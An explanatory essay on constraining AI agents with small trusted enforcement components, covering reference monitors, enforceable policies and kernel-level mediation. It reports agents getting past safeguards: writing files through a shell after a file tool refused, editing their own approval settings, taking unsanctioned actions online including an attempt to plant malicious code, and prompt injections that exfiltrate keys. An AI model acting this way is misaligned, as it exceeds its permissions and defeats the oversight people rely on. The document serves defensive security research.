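# Enforcing constraints on AI agents with small trusted components

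## The idea and the requirements a trusted component must meet

An AI agent is an AI model together with the software that lets it take actions, such as running commands, sending messages or making payments. One way to keep an agent within limits without relying on its good behaviour is to place a small program, called the enforcement component, between the agent and everything it can affect. Each action the agent tries to take first goes to this component as a request, which the component allows or refuses according to a written rule called the policy. The idea comes from a 1972 study for the US Air Force on how people with different security clearances could share one computer.

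### What an agent is

*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model as a function that takes a sequence of tokens (fragments of text) and returns a probability for each possible next token, with no side effects and no lasting memory. Developers turned the model into an agent with four additions. They put it in a loop, so that it chooses each step from the results of the last one, and gave it a standard interface for calling tools. They let it write files and notes that a later session loads again. They then added installable extensions, schedules and background tasks. By 2026 coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex CLI had all of this and ran with the full privileges of the developer who started them. A command that the model picked up from a web page therefore runs with the same privileges as one the user asked for.

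An office agent will serve as a running example. A firm lets it read the payroll file, send email, and pay suppliers up to a budget of 10,000 euros a month. The firm wants to ensure that salary data never reaches anyone outside and that a month's payments never exceed the budget. The agent could break either rule by mistake, by attaching the wrong file or misreading a figure. A supplier's invoice might also contain hidden instructions to attach the payroll file to the reply, an attack known as prompt injection. Or the agent might be pursuing an aim that nobody gave it.

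### Why nobody can vouch for the model

The firm would like a proof that its agent will never do either thing. Such a proof requires a specification, a formal statement of what must hold, and nobody has written one for most of what people want from a language model. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, Nvidia and several American universities, points out that no formal account exists of which actions a model serving as a guard should allow after which histories, so there is no standard against which to prove it correct. The models being guarded have the same problem. A specification for the budget is easy to write, but no known method can establish from a large model's billions of weights what it will output for every text it might read.

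Training makes bad behaviour rarer. According to the position paper, defences inside the model can cut successful attacks substantially, but persistent attackers have kept getting past them. This is partly because a language model receives trusted instructions and untrusted data in a single stream of tokens. Testing cannot guarantee good behaviour either. The International AI Safety Report of 2026, as quoted by Computer Weekly, calls the behaviour of general-purpose models "often difficult to predict, even for developers". Some models can now tell an evaluation from real use and may behave differently in each, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).

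Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, the Air Force report, had met a plainer version of this problem in ordinary software. "Tiger teams" of experts would try to break into a computer system. A team that got in had found a flaw. If a team failed, Anderson's panel pointed out, all anyone could say was that the security of the system was unknown. (No known team had failed yet.)

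An agent can also do damage when nobody is attacking it. Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, reports on a cybersecurity challenge that the UK AI Security Institute ran 122 times with several models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. One agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project, and there was a social engineering campaign to win a maintainer's approval. The agents didn't have to escape the sandbox, the closed environment around them, because they could already do more than anyone had meant to authorise.

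The alternative is to treat the model the way an operating system treats any program, as something that may do anything, and to put the guarantee outside the model. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* makes no assumption about the model's behaviour, so its argument covers a prohibited action whether the cause is an attacker, an error or a misaligned objective. The argument should also hold when the model changes, which matters when firms swap models every few months. Microsoft took a similar approach with its Azure SRE Agent, which helps to run cloud services. Jaloza (2026) explains in *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* that human review limited the agent's autonomy and standing credentials raised the risk, so the company moved control out of the model and into the software around it.

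### Anderson's three requirements

Anderson's panel worried about a user with a legitimate account who could write and run programs on a shared machine. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (Anderson, 1972) reports that the systems of the day gave limited protection against faulty programs and virtually none against deliberate attempts to defeat the controls. To counter deliberate attempts, the panel proposed the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every use of data, programs or devices against a list of what each user may do. The list can be pictured as a table with users and programs down the side, files and devices along the top, and the permitted operations in the cells. The mechanism has to be always invoked, tamper-proof, and small enough to analyse and test completely.

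A tamper-proof, bug-free component still fails if the agent can bypass it. Suppose the office agent's component inspects everything sent through the mail tool, but the agent also has a command line and uses it to post the payroll file to a website. Li and colleagues produced this kind of failure in tests of Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. Its file tool refused to write outside the assigned folder, but its shell tool, which runs arbitrary commands, had no such check. In all five runs with a real model, the agent wrote the file through the shell, in four of them after the file tool had refused. No one had told the model to evade anything; it used the shell to complete its task.

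Checking every request is ineffective if the agent can alter the component that does the checking. The office agent could open the settings file, raise the payment limit from 10,000 to 100,000, and then make a payment that the original limit would have blocked. Amp, a coding agent from Sourcegraph, had a similar weakness because the list of commands it could run without approval was in a file it could edit. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes how a prompt injection could make Amp add entries to that list. Li and colleagues found that Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI would all write to their own settings files in the mode that skips approvals, but the experiment did not test whether the programs then adopted the changes.

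A trusted component must be small because ordinary use may not reveal its mistakes. Suppose a component with several hundred thousand lines of code is always invoked and well protected, but accepts payments of negative amounts and subtracts them from the month's total. An agent could enter a payment of minus 50,000 euros and then pay out 50,000, leaving the total unchanged. Years of ordinary use would not have exposed the flaw if no clerk had ever typed a negative payment. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder that is still the standard list of design principles for security, gives this reason for keeping protection mechanisms small. Normal use does not exercise improper paths, so someone has to inspect the mechanism line by line, which is feasible only if there are few lines.

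Satisfying all the requirements together is harder than satisfying any one of them, as Anderson's own example shows. The Honeywell 635 computer had a hardware register that confined each user's program to its own area of memory. This check was compact and solid, but it was not always invoked, because programs needed the operating system, GCOS III, for input and output, and most of GCOS III ran with the check suspended. Counting GCOS III as part of the reference monitor would bring the monitor to 200,000 or 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse. Anderson concluded that any code that runs without the check is part of the security mechanism and has to meet the same standard. Likewise, if a tool used by an AI agent is exempt from the enforcement component's checks, the tool has to meet the same standard as the component.

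None of the requirements concerns the content of the policy. In *The Reference Monitor Concept as a Unifying Principle in Computer Security Education*, Irvine stresses that the concept does not address whether a policy is appropriate. A flawless component would enforce a budget limit of ten million euros even if that limit were too high.

### Instructing, reviewing and enforcing

The firm has easier options than building such a component. One is to write "never send salary data outside the company" in the agent's prompt. Li and colleagues assessed a range of defences against Anderson's criteria and found that rules in the prompt met none of the criteria. The model may not follow the rule, text injected into the same input can override it, and nobody can verify its effect in advance because that effect depends on a neural network. An instruction doesn't enforce the rule, but the firm should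 still write one because it makes good behaviour more likely.

Or the firm can have a second model review each action. This is an improvement because the reviewer is outside the agent and can judge meaning. It might recognise a salary table that the agent has retyped as a chatty paragraph, which a simple filter on attachments would miss. Li and colleagues tested two such reviewers, one in Claude Code and one in Codex CLI. When the reviewing model returned garbage, an error or nothing, both products blocked the action in all ten combinations tried. With a working model, the Codex reviewer approved 30 of 30 harmless actions and the Claude Code reviewer approved 14 of 15.

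Both reviewers' weak point is their input, which includes the text of the action they are judging. The Codex reviewer also receives the agent's own justification, and its verdict goes into a file that the agent can write. Li and colleagues did not try to craft text that would win approval for a harmful action, so their experiment shows only that the agent's text reaches the reviewer. However, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites attacks that got past both a model and its guard.

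An enforcement component works from a narrower input. For the office agent, it might compare the type of action, the recipient's address, the amount, and its own record of the month's payments with the policy. The agent's arguments for why a transfer is urgent cannot affect the result, because the component does not read them. Modern designs also tie each permission closely to the request, so permission to pay 400 euros to a named supplier cannot be used for any other amount or payee. *Authority-Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (2026) contrasts the older question of whether a user may access an object with the question of whether a particular machine-generated action may receive temporary authorisation.

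### The trusted computing base

The reference monitor's guarantee depends on assumptions that Anderson listed: the system correctly identifies its users, someone guards the building and the communication lines, and the hardware works. If any of these fails, the guarantee no longer holds. The trusted computing base, or TCB, is everything whose failure could void this guarantee. NIST, the American standards institute, defines it in its glossary entry *trusted computing base (TCB)* as the "totality of protection mechanisms within a computer system", including hardware and firmware.

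For the office agent, the list includes the component's program, the policy file, the operating system and processor underneath, and the isolation that prevents the agent from bypassing the component. It also includes the store of passwords for the bank and the mail server, which the component has to hold and the agent must not see. The component needs a trusted clock too, because a monthly budget depends on knowing when the month ends. If it took the date from the agent, the agent could start a new month whenever the money ran out. The agent could also be deceived about the date. When Li and colleagues had a tool return a forged time to coding agents, the agents accepted it in all 15 runs.

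Published designs differ in which components they trust. *Kairos* (2026) trusts the isolation layer, the monitor and the host computer. It assumes that the agent may be fully adversarial, but that the company supplying the model does not collude with an attacker, because the channel to that company counts as internal. Under these assumptions, it guarantees that every effect leaving the isolated environment passes through the monitor, that no effect becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it, and that a refused effect never becomes visible outside. These guarantees hold whatever the monitor decides, so they do not ensure that its decisions are correct. *Right to History* (2026) trusts a small kernel and the hardware, and distrusts the agent because it is non-deterministic and cannot be formally verified. A small TCB is feasible to verify, but the paper only assumes that its kernel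 is correct and leaves a machine-checked proof for future work.

### Four principles from 1975

Saltzer and Schroeder list eight principles. One of them, complete mediation, is the same as Anderson's "always invoked" requirement. Four others often come up in designs for agents.

Least privilege means giving every program only the privileges its job needs. This limits the damage from an error and leaves fewer programs to audit when something goes wrong. If the firm splits the office agent in two, so that the half that writes to suppliers cannot open the payroll file, much of the email problem disappears before any component has to make a decision. The companion report on agents in the *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) puts least privilege first among its ten principles. The principle is awkward to apply to agents, though. A phone app does a fixed set of things and can declare its permissions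 on installation, whereas an agent gets its task in ordinary language, often with details missing, and finds out what access it needs as it works.

Refusal by default (Saltzer and Schroeder's "fail-safe defaults") means that the policy lists what is allowed and the component refuses everything else. This makes mistakes easier to notice, because someone will soon complain if a legitimate supplier is missing from the list, whereas a fraudulent supplier missing from a list of forbidden ones may go unnoticed. The principle does not protect against a bad entry on the list of what is allowed. Claude Code, for example, required human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown addresses but let "ping", a harmless-looking network test, run freely. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes how hidden instructions in a code file could make the agent read secret keys and send them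 out inside the address lookup that ping performs.

Separation of privilege requires two separately held keys to open one lock, so that, in Saltzer and Schroeder's words, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient". The firm might want two people to approve any change to the budget. Of the four principles, only this one deals directly with someone being talked into a mistake. It works only to the extent that the keyholders are independent, and two copies of one model, or two managers reading the same summary by the agent, are less independent than they look.

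Economy of mechanism, the last of the four, requires a simple and small design. All the principles were meant as warnings, with a violation marking a part of the design that needs closer review, but this one also determines what the approach can express.

### What smallness costs

The budget rule fits in a few lines of code. The component adds the new amount to the month's total, compares the sum with the limit, and refuses if the sum is larger. An engineer can reason about every possible input, including negative amounts, and prove that no sequence of requests can push the total over the limit. Larger programs can be verified too. Li and colleagues cite seL4, a formally verified operating-system kernel, as evidence that a real system can meet Anderson's standard.

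The salary rule is harder to enforce because recognizing "salary data" requires understanding what the data means, which a small program cannot do. The component could refuse all outside email once the agent opens the payroll file. That is easy to verify but would also block many harmless emails. The component could instead follow labels, which are marks that stay with data when a program copies or combines it. A rule such as "pay only genuine invoices" is even harder to enforce, since nothing in a payment request shows whether the invoice is genuine. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* makes the same point about "sensitive" and "harmful", whose interpretation depends on context and which formal policy languages cannot express.

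Anderson's panel faced this trade-off in 1972 and was willing to give up functionality for security. It thought a secure system for answering database queries was feasible on existing machines, provided that users could only submit queries. Allowing general programming made security unattainable. A modern equivalent is an agent whose only tool is "pay an approved supplier against a purchase order", which is easy to constrain but much less useful than an agent with a command line.

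If the firm is unwilling to give up functionality, it can replace the rule with a checkable approximation, such as a list of approved suppliers. It can require the agent to attach a formal proof that a request meets some condition, which a small program can check even if it could never have found the proof. Or it can pass the question to a person or another model. This last option brings back a discretionary decision, because the person or model must weigh reasons and evidence, and the result depends on how the agent in the office presents them.

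Can engineers build a component that meets Anderson's requirements against an agent that is actively looking for gaps? If they can, how much does that help when the agent can influence the people who write the policy, grant exceptions and can switch the component off?

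## Which rules can be enforced by watching and blocking actions

A component can meet all of Anderson's requirements and still be unable to enforce a given rule, because some rules depend on things that nobody can observe while an agent is acting. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider studied mechanisms that observe each step a program is about to take and can only allow the step or end the program. Their decisions can be based on what the program has done so far, but not on what it will do later or would have done with other data. Schneider proved that such mechanisms can enforce only safety properties, which are rules of the form "this never happens".

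### Runs, prefixes and safety properties

A run is the sequence of actions an agent takes, such as opening an invoice, paying 400 euros and emailing the supplier. It can stop or go on forever. A prefix is the part of a run up to some point, and it is all a component has to go on when a request arrives. Let σ stand for a run and σ[..i] for its first i actions, and let τσ be a finite run τ followed by σ. P(σ) means that the rule accepts σ. Schneider derives three conditions that an enforceable rule must meet:

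1. An agent complies exactly when P(σ) is true of every run σ it can produce. The rule has to judge each run separately, because the component only ever sees one.
2. If P(τ) is false, then P(τσ) is false for every continuation σ. The agent might stop at any moment, so the component cannot let a violation through in the hope that a later action will repair it.
3. If P(σ) is false, then P(σ[..i]) is false for some i. Every violation has to show after finitely many actions, since a component that needs forever to reach a verdict never refuses anything.

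The office agent's budget rule meets these conditions. The agent breaks the rule at a definite moment, when a payment takes the month's total above 10,000 euros, and nothing it does afterwards undoes the violation. Rules about who may open which file also meet the conditions.

Safety properties are easy to combine. If the firm runs one component for the budget and another for the payroll file, the pair enforces both rules, because each component only removes runs, and removing runs never breaks a safety property. For the same reason, a component that refuses every action enforces the budget, so a useful component must also leave compliant runs unchanged.

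Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, extends the result to AI agents that call tools. Ray considers a gate that must decide before each irreversible call and must never alter a compliant run. Leaving aside rules that no run can satisfy, such a gate can enforce exactly those safety properties whose acceptable prefixes it can recognise. The theorem takes certain yes-or-no facts as given, such as whether an email contains personal data, which in practice only a fallible judge can determine. The proof covers what the gate does with the judge's answer, but not whether that answer is right.

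### A rule as a two-state machine

Schneider writes safety properties as security automata. An automaton has a set of states, a starting state, and a table of transitions giving the next state for each action. If the table has no transition for an action, the component refuses it. For the office agent, the rule "no external email after reading the payroll file" needs two states:

| Current state | Agent opens payroll file | Agent sends external email | Any other action |
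|---|---|---|---|
| Unread (start) | allow, move to Read | allow, stay in Unread | allow, stay in Unread |
| Read | allow, stay in Read | no transition: refuse | allow, stay in Read |

Suppose the agent emails a supplier about a late delivery, opens the payroll file, and then sends a summary to the finance director inside the firm. The component starts in Unread and allows the supplier email without changing state. It then allows the agent to open the file and moves to Read. It also allows the message to the director, which counts as "any other action".

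If the agent instead opens the payroll file before emailing the supplier, the component is already in Read when the agent tries to send the email. Read has no transition for external email, so the component blocks it, even though the email is about a delivery and contains no salary data. The component cannot safely return to Unread until the firm has wiped the agent's memory and any notes it saved, since either could contain a salary figure.

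Schneider warns that an automaton like this captures the intended rule only if "send" covers every way of sending, including ways "buried deep within the bowels" of the system. For example, a bank transfer usually carries a line of reference text, so under the table above, the agent could open the payroll file and then put a salary in the reference of a payment to a supplier.

Two states are enough here, but enforcing the budget rule requires keeping a running total. In theory an automaton may have infinitely many states, but Schneider expected real policies to need only modest storage. Current designs such as *Tether* (2026), a policy engine for agents, also keep a security state that each action updates.

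### Liveness and comparisons between runs

"Every supplier eventually gets a reply" is a liveness property, a rule that something good must happen at some point. However many actions the agent has taken without replying, it could still reply later. No single action breaks the rule, so the component can't enforce it by blocking actions.

Adding a deadline can make a rule enforceable, but the component still cannot make the agent act. "The agent replies within 50 actions of opening an invoice" is a safety property, because the fiftieth action without a reply violates it. The component can prevent that violation by halting the agent after 49 actions. The rule then holds, but the supplier still has no reply. Schneider similarly notes that once a seller has taken a customer's money, an automaton can block every action except delivery but cannot make the seller deliver.

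Deadlines in seconds are harder to enforce. They are also safety properties, but a component that can stop a program cannot stop time from passing. Basin et al. (2012) refined Schneider's result to account for this, separating actions that a component can prevent from events that it can only observe, such as a clock tick. The monthly budget is still enforceable under this distinction, because the component has to observe the date but only has to prevent a payment.

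Secrecy rules fail for a different reason, which is that a single run may not reveal a leak. Suppose the agent emails a supplier to propose a meeting on Thursday. If it would have proposed Friday had the director's salary been higher, the choice of day carries information about the salary. Detecting this requires comparing the run with another in which only the payroll file was different.

Formally, this requirement is noninterference: any two runs with the same public inputs must have the same public outputs, whatever their secret inputs. Noninterference is a hyperproperty, a rule about the whole set of runs a program can produce. As with the budget rule, a finite amount of evidence can show a violation. *Journey Beyond Full Abstraction* (2018) gives Clarkson and Schneider's definition of a hypersafety property, in which the "bad thing" is a finite set of finite prefixes of runs. Showing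 a violation takes one prefix for an ordinary safety property and two for common forms of noninterference, but a monitor only ever has one.

### Altering, delaying and inserting actions

Schneider's monitor ends the program at the first attempted violation, whereas components for AI agents usually refuse the request and let the agent continue. According to Schneider, letting a monitor choose between these responses does not let it enforce more rules. A monitor that always had to let the program continue would enforce fewer, because a few safety properties leave the program with no acceptable next step.

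Edit automata are more powerful because they can suppress an action, insert one of their own, or hold an action back and release it later. This lets them enforce some liveness properties, such as "the agent eventually confirms every payment to the supplier". The automaton holds each payment until the agent asks to send the confirmation, then releases both. If no confirmation comes, the payment never goes out and the rule holds. Rules of this type are called infinite renewal properties. An infinite run satisfies such a property exactly when infinitely many of its prefixes do. In the example, the prefixes that satisfy the rule are those in which every payment so far has its confirmation.

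If every run is finite and the automaton can hold back any number of actions, it can enforce any rule that a computer can check. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) describes how the automaton suppresses every action until the run is over, inspects the whole run, and then either replays it or discards it. An office agent controlled this way would have to finish its day's work without receiving any response from the outside world.

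Even a short delay can stop the agent, because it might need the bank's reference number to write the confirmation, and the bank will not issue one until the payment goes out. Ray proves that a gate that has to decide before each irreversible call cannot enforce the confirmation rule. If the gate allows the payment, the confirmation may never follow, and if it refuses, it may block an agent that would have complied. Letting the gate substitute a different action does not help with this rule, although it can make other refusals less disruptive. The firm's best option is probably to replace the two tools with one that pays and confirms together, so the agent cannot request a payment alone.

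Holding actions back works well when the delay is short and nobody needs an immediate answer. *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (2026) applies this to text that a language model sends in pieces. Its filter releases pieces as they arrive and withholds the one that would complete a violation.

### Answering at once, without looking inside

*Runtime Enforcement of Security Policies on Black Box Reactive Programs* (Ngo, Massacci and colleagues, 2015) studies a component under two restrictions that suit AI agents. The component must deal with each event before the next one arrives, so it cannot hold actions back indefinitely. It also cannot inspect the program's internals, only its inputs and outputs. It can, however, change outputs and run extra copies of the program on different inputs.

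Because of the first restriction, the component cannot enforce the confirmation rule or any rule like it. Ngo and colleagues prove that such a component can enforce only hypersafety properties. Running extra copies of the program, however, lets it enforce noninterference, which no ordinary monitor can enforce exactly. The component runs a second copy of the program on the same inputs with the secrets removed. If the public outputs of the two copies differ, it sends the second copy's output. A program that already leaked no secrets behaves exactly as before.

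For the office agent, a copy without the payroll file would write all the emails to suppliers. The proof assumes a deterministic program, but language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two copies could differ by chance. The firm would have to make both copies use the same random choices, and stop the second copy from paying every invoice again. For rules that compare more than two runs, the general construction is very inefficient, and the paper gives no efficient version for one of its own examples, a secret split into many shares that no set of runs may reveal in full.

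A component that must answer at once also has to refuse any action that would make a later violation unavoidable, as well as any action that breaks the rule itself. Ngo and colleagues construct a safety property for which no algorithm can detect when a violation has become unavoidable, so no component of the kind they study can enforce it. They also show how to build a component for any hypersafety property that at least one program satisfies and for which an algorithm can detect this. Budgets and permission lists are easy cases, because refusing the next action, such as a payment, always leaves an acceptable run.

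### What a computer would have to work out

Hamlen and colleagues classify enforcement mechanisms by the computation they need. They model the untrusted program as a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, with no limit on time or memory. The results are as follows:

| Mechanism | How it works | Rules within its reach | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static analysis | Reads the program and accepts or rejects it before it runs | Decidable: an algorithm gives a correct yes or no for every program | "Stops within 100 steps" |
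| Execution monitor | Watches the program run and intervenes | At most co-recursively enumerable: an algorithm finds every violating program eventually, but may search forever on a compliant one | "Never writes to the disk's boot sector" |
| Program rewriting | Changes the program before it runs, preserving the behaviour of compliant programs | Matches no level of the standard hierarchy of undecidable problems | "Behaves as if the secret file did not exist" |

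The rules a monitor can enforce are those that are both co-recursively enumerable and enforceable by rewriting, which is why the monitor's row includes the words "at most". Researchers had earlier thought that monitors could enforce all co-recursively enumerable rules and no others. Hamlen and colleagues found some that no monitor can enforce, because the monitor has no suitable way to intervene or detects the violation too late. In one of their examples, a program signals that it has finished with a shared resource, and the system gives the resource to someone else. If the first program then uses it again, the monitor detects the violation but can no longer take the resource back.

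Rewriting can enforce more rules because the rewriter doesn't have to decide whether a program breaks them. To protect the secret file, it changes the program so that every directory listing omits the file. Programs that would have ignored the file behave as before, and the rest can no longer react to it. Nobody can rewrite a language model's weights this precisely, but Ngo and colleagues looked for a rule that rewriting can enforce and a black-box component cannot, and did not find one. They assumed that programs always respond to each input.

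A monitor can enforce the boot-sector rule even though no algorithm can always predict whether a program will break it. Any computation can be put in a program that writes to the boot sector once the computation finishes. Predicting whether that program breaks the rule means predicting whether the computation finishes, which is Turing's halting problem and is undecidable. The monitor doesn't need to predict this because it can refuse the write when the program attempts it. Similarly, nobody can work out in general whether the office agent will ever try to overspend, but a monitor can check whether a particular payment would exceed the budget with one addition and one comparison.

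### Why approval in advance has to be over-cautious

Waiting is not always possible. If an agent writes a script and asks to run it where the component cannot watch it, the component has to judge the script from its text, which can be hard. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a short script that searches the even numbers greater than 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden action if it finds one. The script is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was still unresolved when the paper appeared in November 2026.

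Pérez-Acle proves that checkable evidence can confirm every violation of a prohibition but not every case of compliance. For noninterference and "always answers eventually", it can confirm neither all violations nor all cases of compliance. Any set of approval rules that never approves an unsafe program must therefore reject infinitely many safe ones. The paper constructs one of these safe programs, a script that searches for its own certificate of approval and does the forbidden thing if it finds it. A certificate would make the script unsafe, so sound rules can never certify it. Its search therefore never succeeds, and the script is safe.

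A time limit makes it decidable whether a script is safe, since the component can run the script in a sandbox and see what happens. But a checker that is always right must take about as long on some scripts as running them would. Faster checkers will reject some safe scripts or allow some unsafe ones.

How much this matters depends on who writes the scripts. Pérez-Acle tested 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe, and every violation found appeared within 128 steps. Random programs rarely hide violations, but an agent looking for a way past the check could write one that does, and the theorem fully applies to such programs. A simple check also rejected many safe models, even tiny ones whose safety can be determined exactly. Accepting only models that contain no forbidden action let through 71.9% of the safe models with three states and 47.3% of those with five.

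Similarly, monitors that can't enforce the intended rule exactly also block some harmless actions, as when the two-state automaton blocked the email about the delivery. Schneider observes that every monitor said to prevent information flow enforces a stronger rule that implies the intended one.

The language for writing rules can become too powerful to analyse. As a basic check for typing errors, someone maintaining the firm's policy would want to know whether a given rule can ever refuse anything. Ray shows that no algorithm can answer this in general if the language has two counters that can go up and down and that rules can test for zero. An algorithm can answer it if counters only go up and conditions only compare each counter with a fixed limit. Rules in this restricted language can still express spending caps and "send nothing after the user revokes access".

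### What a refusal gives away

A refusal itself gives an agent information. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) describes an agent that tries to read a person's salary record and is refused. The agent receives no data, but it can now infer that the record exists and that somebody thought it worth protecting. If it mentions this in a later email, a system that tracks copied data won't detect the leak, because the agent never received any data to copy.

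Removing some of a system's possible runs can never break a safety property, but it can break noninterference, because which runs are missing may depend on the secret. Suppose the agent has no access to the payroll file, and the firm adds a filter that compares outgoing emails with the real salaries and blocks any email that contains one. Whether an email is blocked now depends on the salaries. The filter could therefore disclose them, since twenty yes-or-no verdicts can distinguish about a million possibilities.

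The two-state automaton avoids this problem because its verdicts depend only on what the agent has done, so the agent learns nothing about the contents of the payroll file from a refusal. Where possible, a component for a secrecy rule should base its decisions on information the agent may already have. It should also give the same answer for forbidden and nonexistent files, or leave forbidden files out of the listing, as Hamlen and colleagues' rewriter does. However, vague refusals make it harder for an honest agent to correct a mistake.

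Chinaei's own design records each refusal and treats the agent's next tool call as possibly influenced by it. This blocked the leak in a test scenario, but treating only the next call this way is a rule of thumb. An agent can remember a refusal for more than one step, and many calls that follow a refusal are harmless.

Refusals change behaviour in other ways too. Ray ran an agent on 389 tasks containing planted attacks, with and without a small language model as the gate. In 34 tasks the attack succeeded only without the gate, and in 5 it succeeded only with it. Records of how an agent behaves without a gate are therefore a poor guide to what it will do after a refusal. This makes no difference for the budget, because the component checks each new payment against the same limit whatever prompted it. For a secrecy rule whose verdicts depend on the secret, the firm may do better to use Schneider's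 original remedy and end the run at the first refusal, so that the agent cannot try again and compare the answers.

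## Making every action pass through the component

A component can refuse only the actions that reach it. Complete mediation, Anderson's "always invoked" requirement, is hard to achieve when an agent can use a command line, because a single command can start programs that read files, open network connections and start other programs.

### One command, many effects

In *AgentBouncer*, Joos and Pradel (2026) gave a coding agent a tool that checked whether a proposed code change was well formed but also silently deleted a system file containing password data. Neither the call nor its output looked unusual, so two defences that read only prompts and tool calls let it through. A third avoided the attack only because it refused 31 of the agent's 39 harmless calls, so the agent never got as far as using the tool. A fourth monitored what programs were doing and flagged the deletion, but it killed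 the program only after the file was gone.

The text of a command shows very little of what the command will do. Programs act on the world through system calls, which are requests to the kernel (the core of the operating system) to open a file, start another program or use the network. In Joos and Pradel's tests, an ordinary coding task with no attack required an average of 28,167 decisions about system calls. Predicting these calls from the command is so unreliable that *Tether* first runs each command on a disposable layer over the file system to see what it does.

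Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ActPlane*, measured how many rule violations a check on tool calls misses. They took 38 rules from the instruction files of real software projects, such as "run the tests before committing", and had an agent break each rule in three ways: directly, inside a script, and behind a harmless-looking command. Three checkers that looked only at tool calls detected between 34% and 40% of the 114 violations and did worst on the hidden ones. Rules enforced in the kernel detected 77.2%. A language model had written the kernel rules, and some were too narrow. After the model revised them once, detection rose to 94.7%, although the model could see the missed cases while revising.

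### Four places for the component

The firm could put its component in any of four places. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026), a specification for controlling agents' actions, compares several of them by what a component there can observe and how an agent might bypass it.

| Place | What it can observe | What it misses | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the agent's software | The user's request, the conversation, and each tool call with its arguments | Calls that skip the check, and whatever a script does once it is running | Developers having added the check to every tool |
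| Tool gateway, a server between the agent and its tools | The name and arguments of each call sent through it | Shell commands, local files and direct connections | Network settings that leave no other route, and tools that do what they claim |
| Operating-system kernel | Every file, process and network operation, whichever program makes it | The purpose of an operation, and the content of encrypted traffic | The kernel itself |
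| Network edge | Where traffic is going, and its content if the component can decrypt it | Changes to local files | A setting that forces all traffic through it |

A check inside the agent's software has access to the most information but is the easiest to bypass. Developers usually add it by wrapping each tool in a few lines of code that call the component first. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) points out that if they forget one tool, its actions go ahead silently. The operating system can prevent this for network traffic by refusing any connection that doesn't go through the component, but files and memory that programs share need separate rules.

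Checks in the kernel are the hardest to bypass, but the kernel has little information about what an action means. When the office agent pays a supplier 400 euros, a check inside its software receives the payee and the amount. The kernel only handles encrypted bytes sent to the bank's address, so it has no amount to add to the month's total. A kernel rule can also be too literal. Zheng and colleagues note that a rule against running the program "git" does not stop an agent from using a different program that does the same job.

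Refusals from the kernel are also hard to interpret, because a program normally receives only an error code. When agents received a generic refusal, they then complied with the rule in 31.4% of the cases the kernel had detected. When the refusal stated which rule applied and what to do instead, they complied in 97.7%.

These weaknesses are a reason to enforce constraints in more than one place. In Joos and Pradel's system, the kernel blocks every outside connection except those to a proxy, a program that relays network traffic. The proxy decrypts web requests, so it can check the full address and content of each one. For the office agent, the kernel could block every route to the bank except through a gateway that can read payment requests and keep the running total. If the agent runs on a vendor's computers, the firm controls none of these places and needs the vendor to provide a point of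 control.

Under complete mediation, the component must still decide which actions to allow. Joos and Pradel's system permits 60 kinds of operation on a fixed list and uses a language model to judge the rest. To measure the model's contribution, they also ran the system without it and refused everything outside the list. This stopped all 340 of their attacks, but the agent could solve only 8.24% of its ordinary coding tasks. With the model as judge, the agent solved 72.94% of the tasks, about as many as with no defence, and 10.59% of the attacks succeeded. In most of the successful attacks, the model had evaluated the critical operation and allowed it, often because reading one file did not look harmful by itself. The average task took 108 seconds instead of 60, even though the model judged only about 8 of the 28,167 operations.

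### Setting limits for each file

*ContractWarden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses the Linux kernel to enforce limits that a person sets for each task. The person keeps a list of files and folders that matter. Before the task starts, a language model proposes one of three settings for each item: "allow" adds no restriction, "deny" blocks access, and "no_egress" lets a program read the item but then bars that program from the network. The person makes the final choice, and the proposal has no effect until then.

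An agent that started before its limits were in place could briefly act without them. To prevent this, a launcher creates the agent's process but pauses it before any of the agent's code runs. A privileged program then checks that the settings cover every listed item exactly once, installs them in the kernel, attaches them to the paused process, and reads them back. The launcher lets the agent's code run only if every step succeeds.

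To enforce "no_egress", the kernel has to follow data from one program to another. It gives each process or file x a state S(x) = ⟨L(x), E(x)⟩, where L(x) records which tasks have influenced x, and E(x) is 1 if x may not send anything to the network. Whenever data might pass from x to y, the kernel updates y:

S(y) ← ⟨L(x) ∨ L(y), E(x) ∨ E(y)⟩

The symbol ∨ means "or", so y is barred from the network if either x or y already was. The agent cannot turn E back from 1 to 0. Suppose the payroll file is set to "no_egress" and the office agent copies some salaries into a notes file, which a second program opens and tries to send out. The agent's process, the notes file and the second program each pick up the restriction in turn, so the attempt fails. Opening the connection before reading the payroll file doesn't get around the restriction, because the kernel checks again each time a program sends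 something.

Cui and colleagues wrote 19 tests and ran each 30 times, and all 570 runs passed. The tests covered restricted data passing through files and through several kinds of direct link between programs, files being renamed, and the set-up failing partway. They were based on the designers' list of threats, so they are good evidence that the system works as intended but weaker evidence that the list was complete.

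The checks slowed programs that did nothing but open and read files by about 12 to 13% on a virtual machine and by 36 to 62% on a physical one. Zheng and colleagues reported a 1.9% slowdown for their own kernel rules, but they measured it by replaying an agent's actions, which included many pauses for the model. On the file-reading workloads, their system was the slower of the two.

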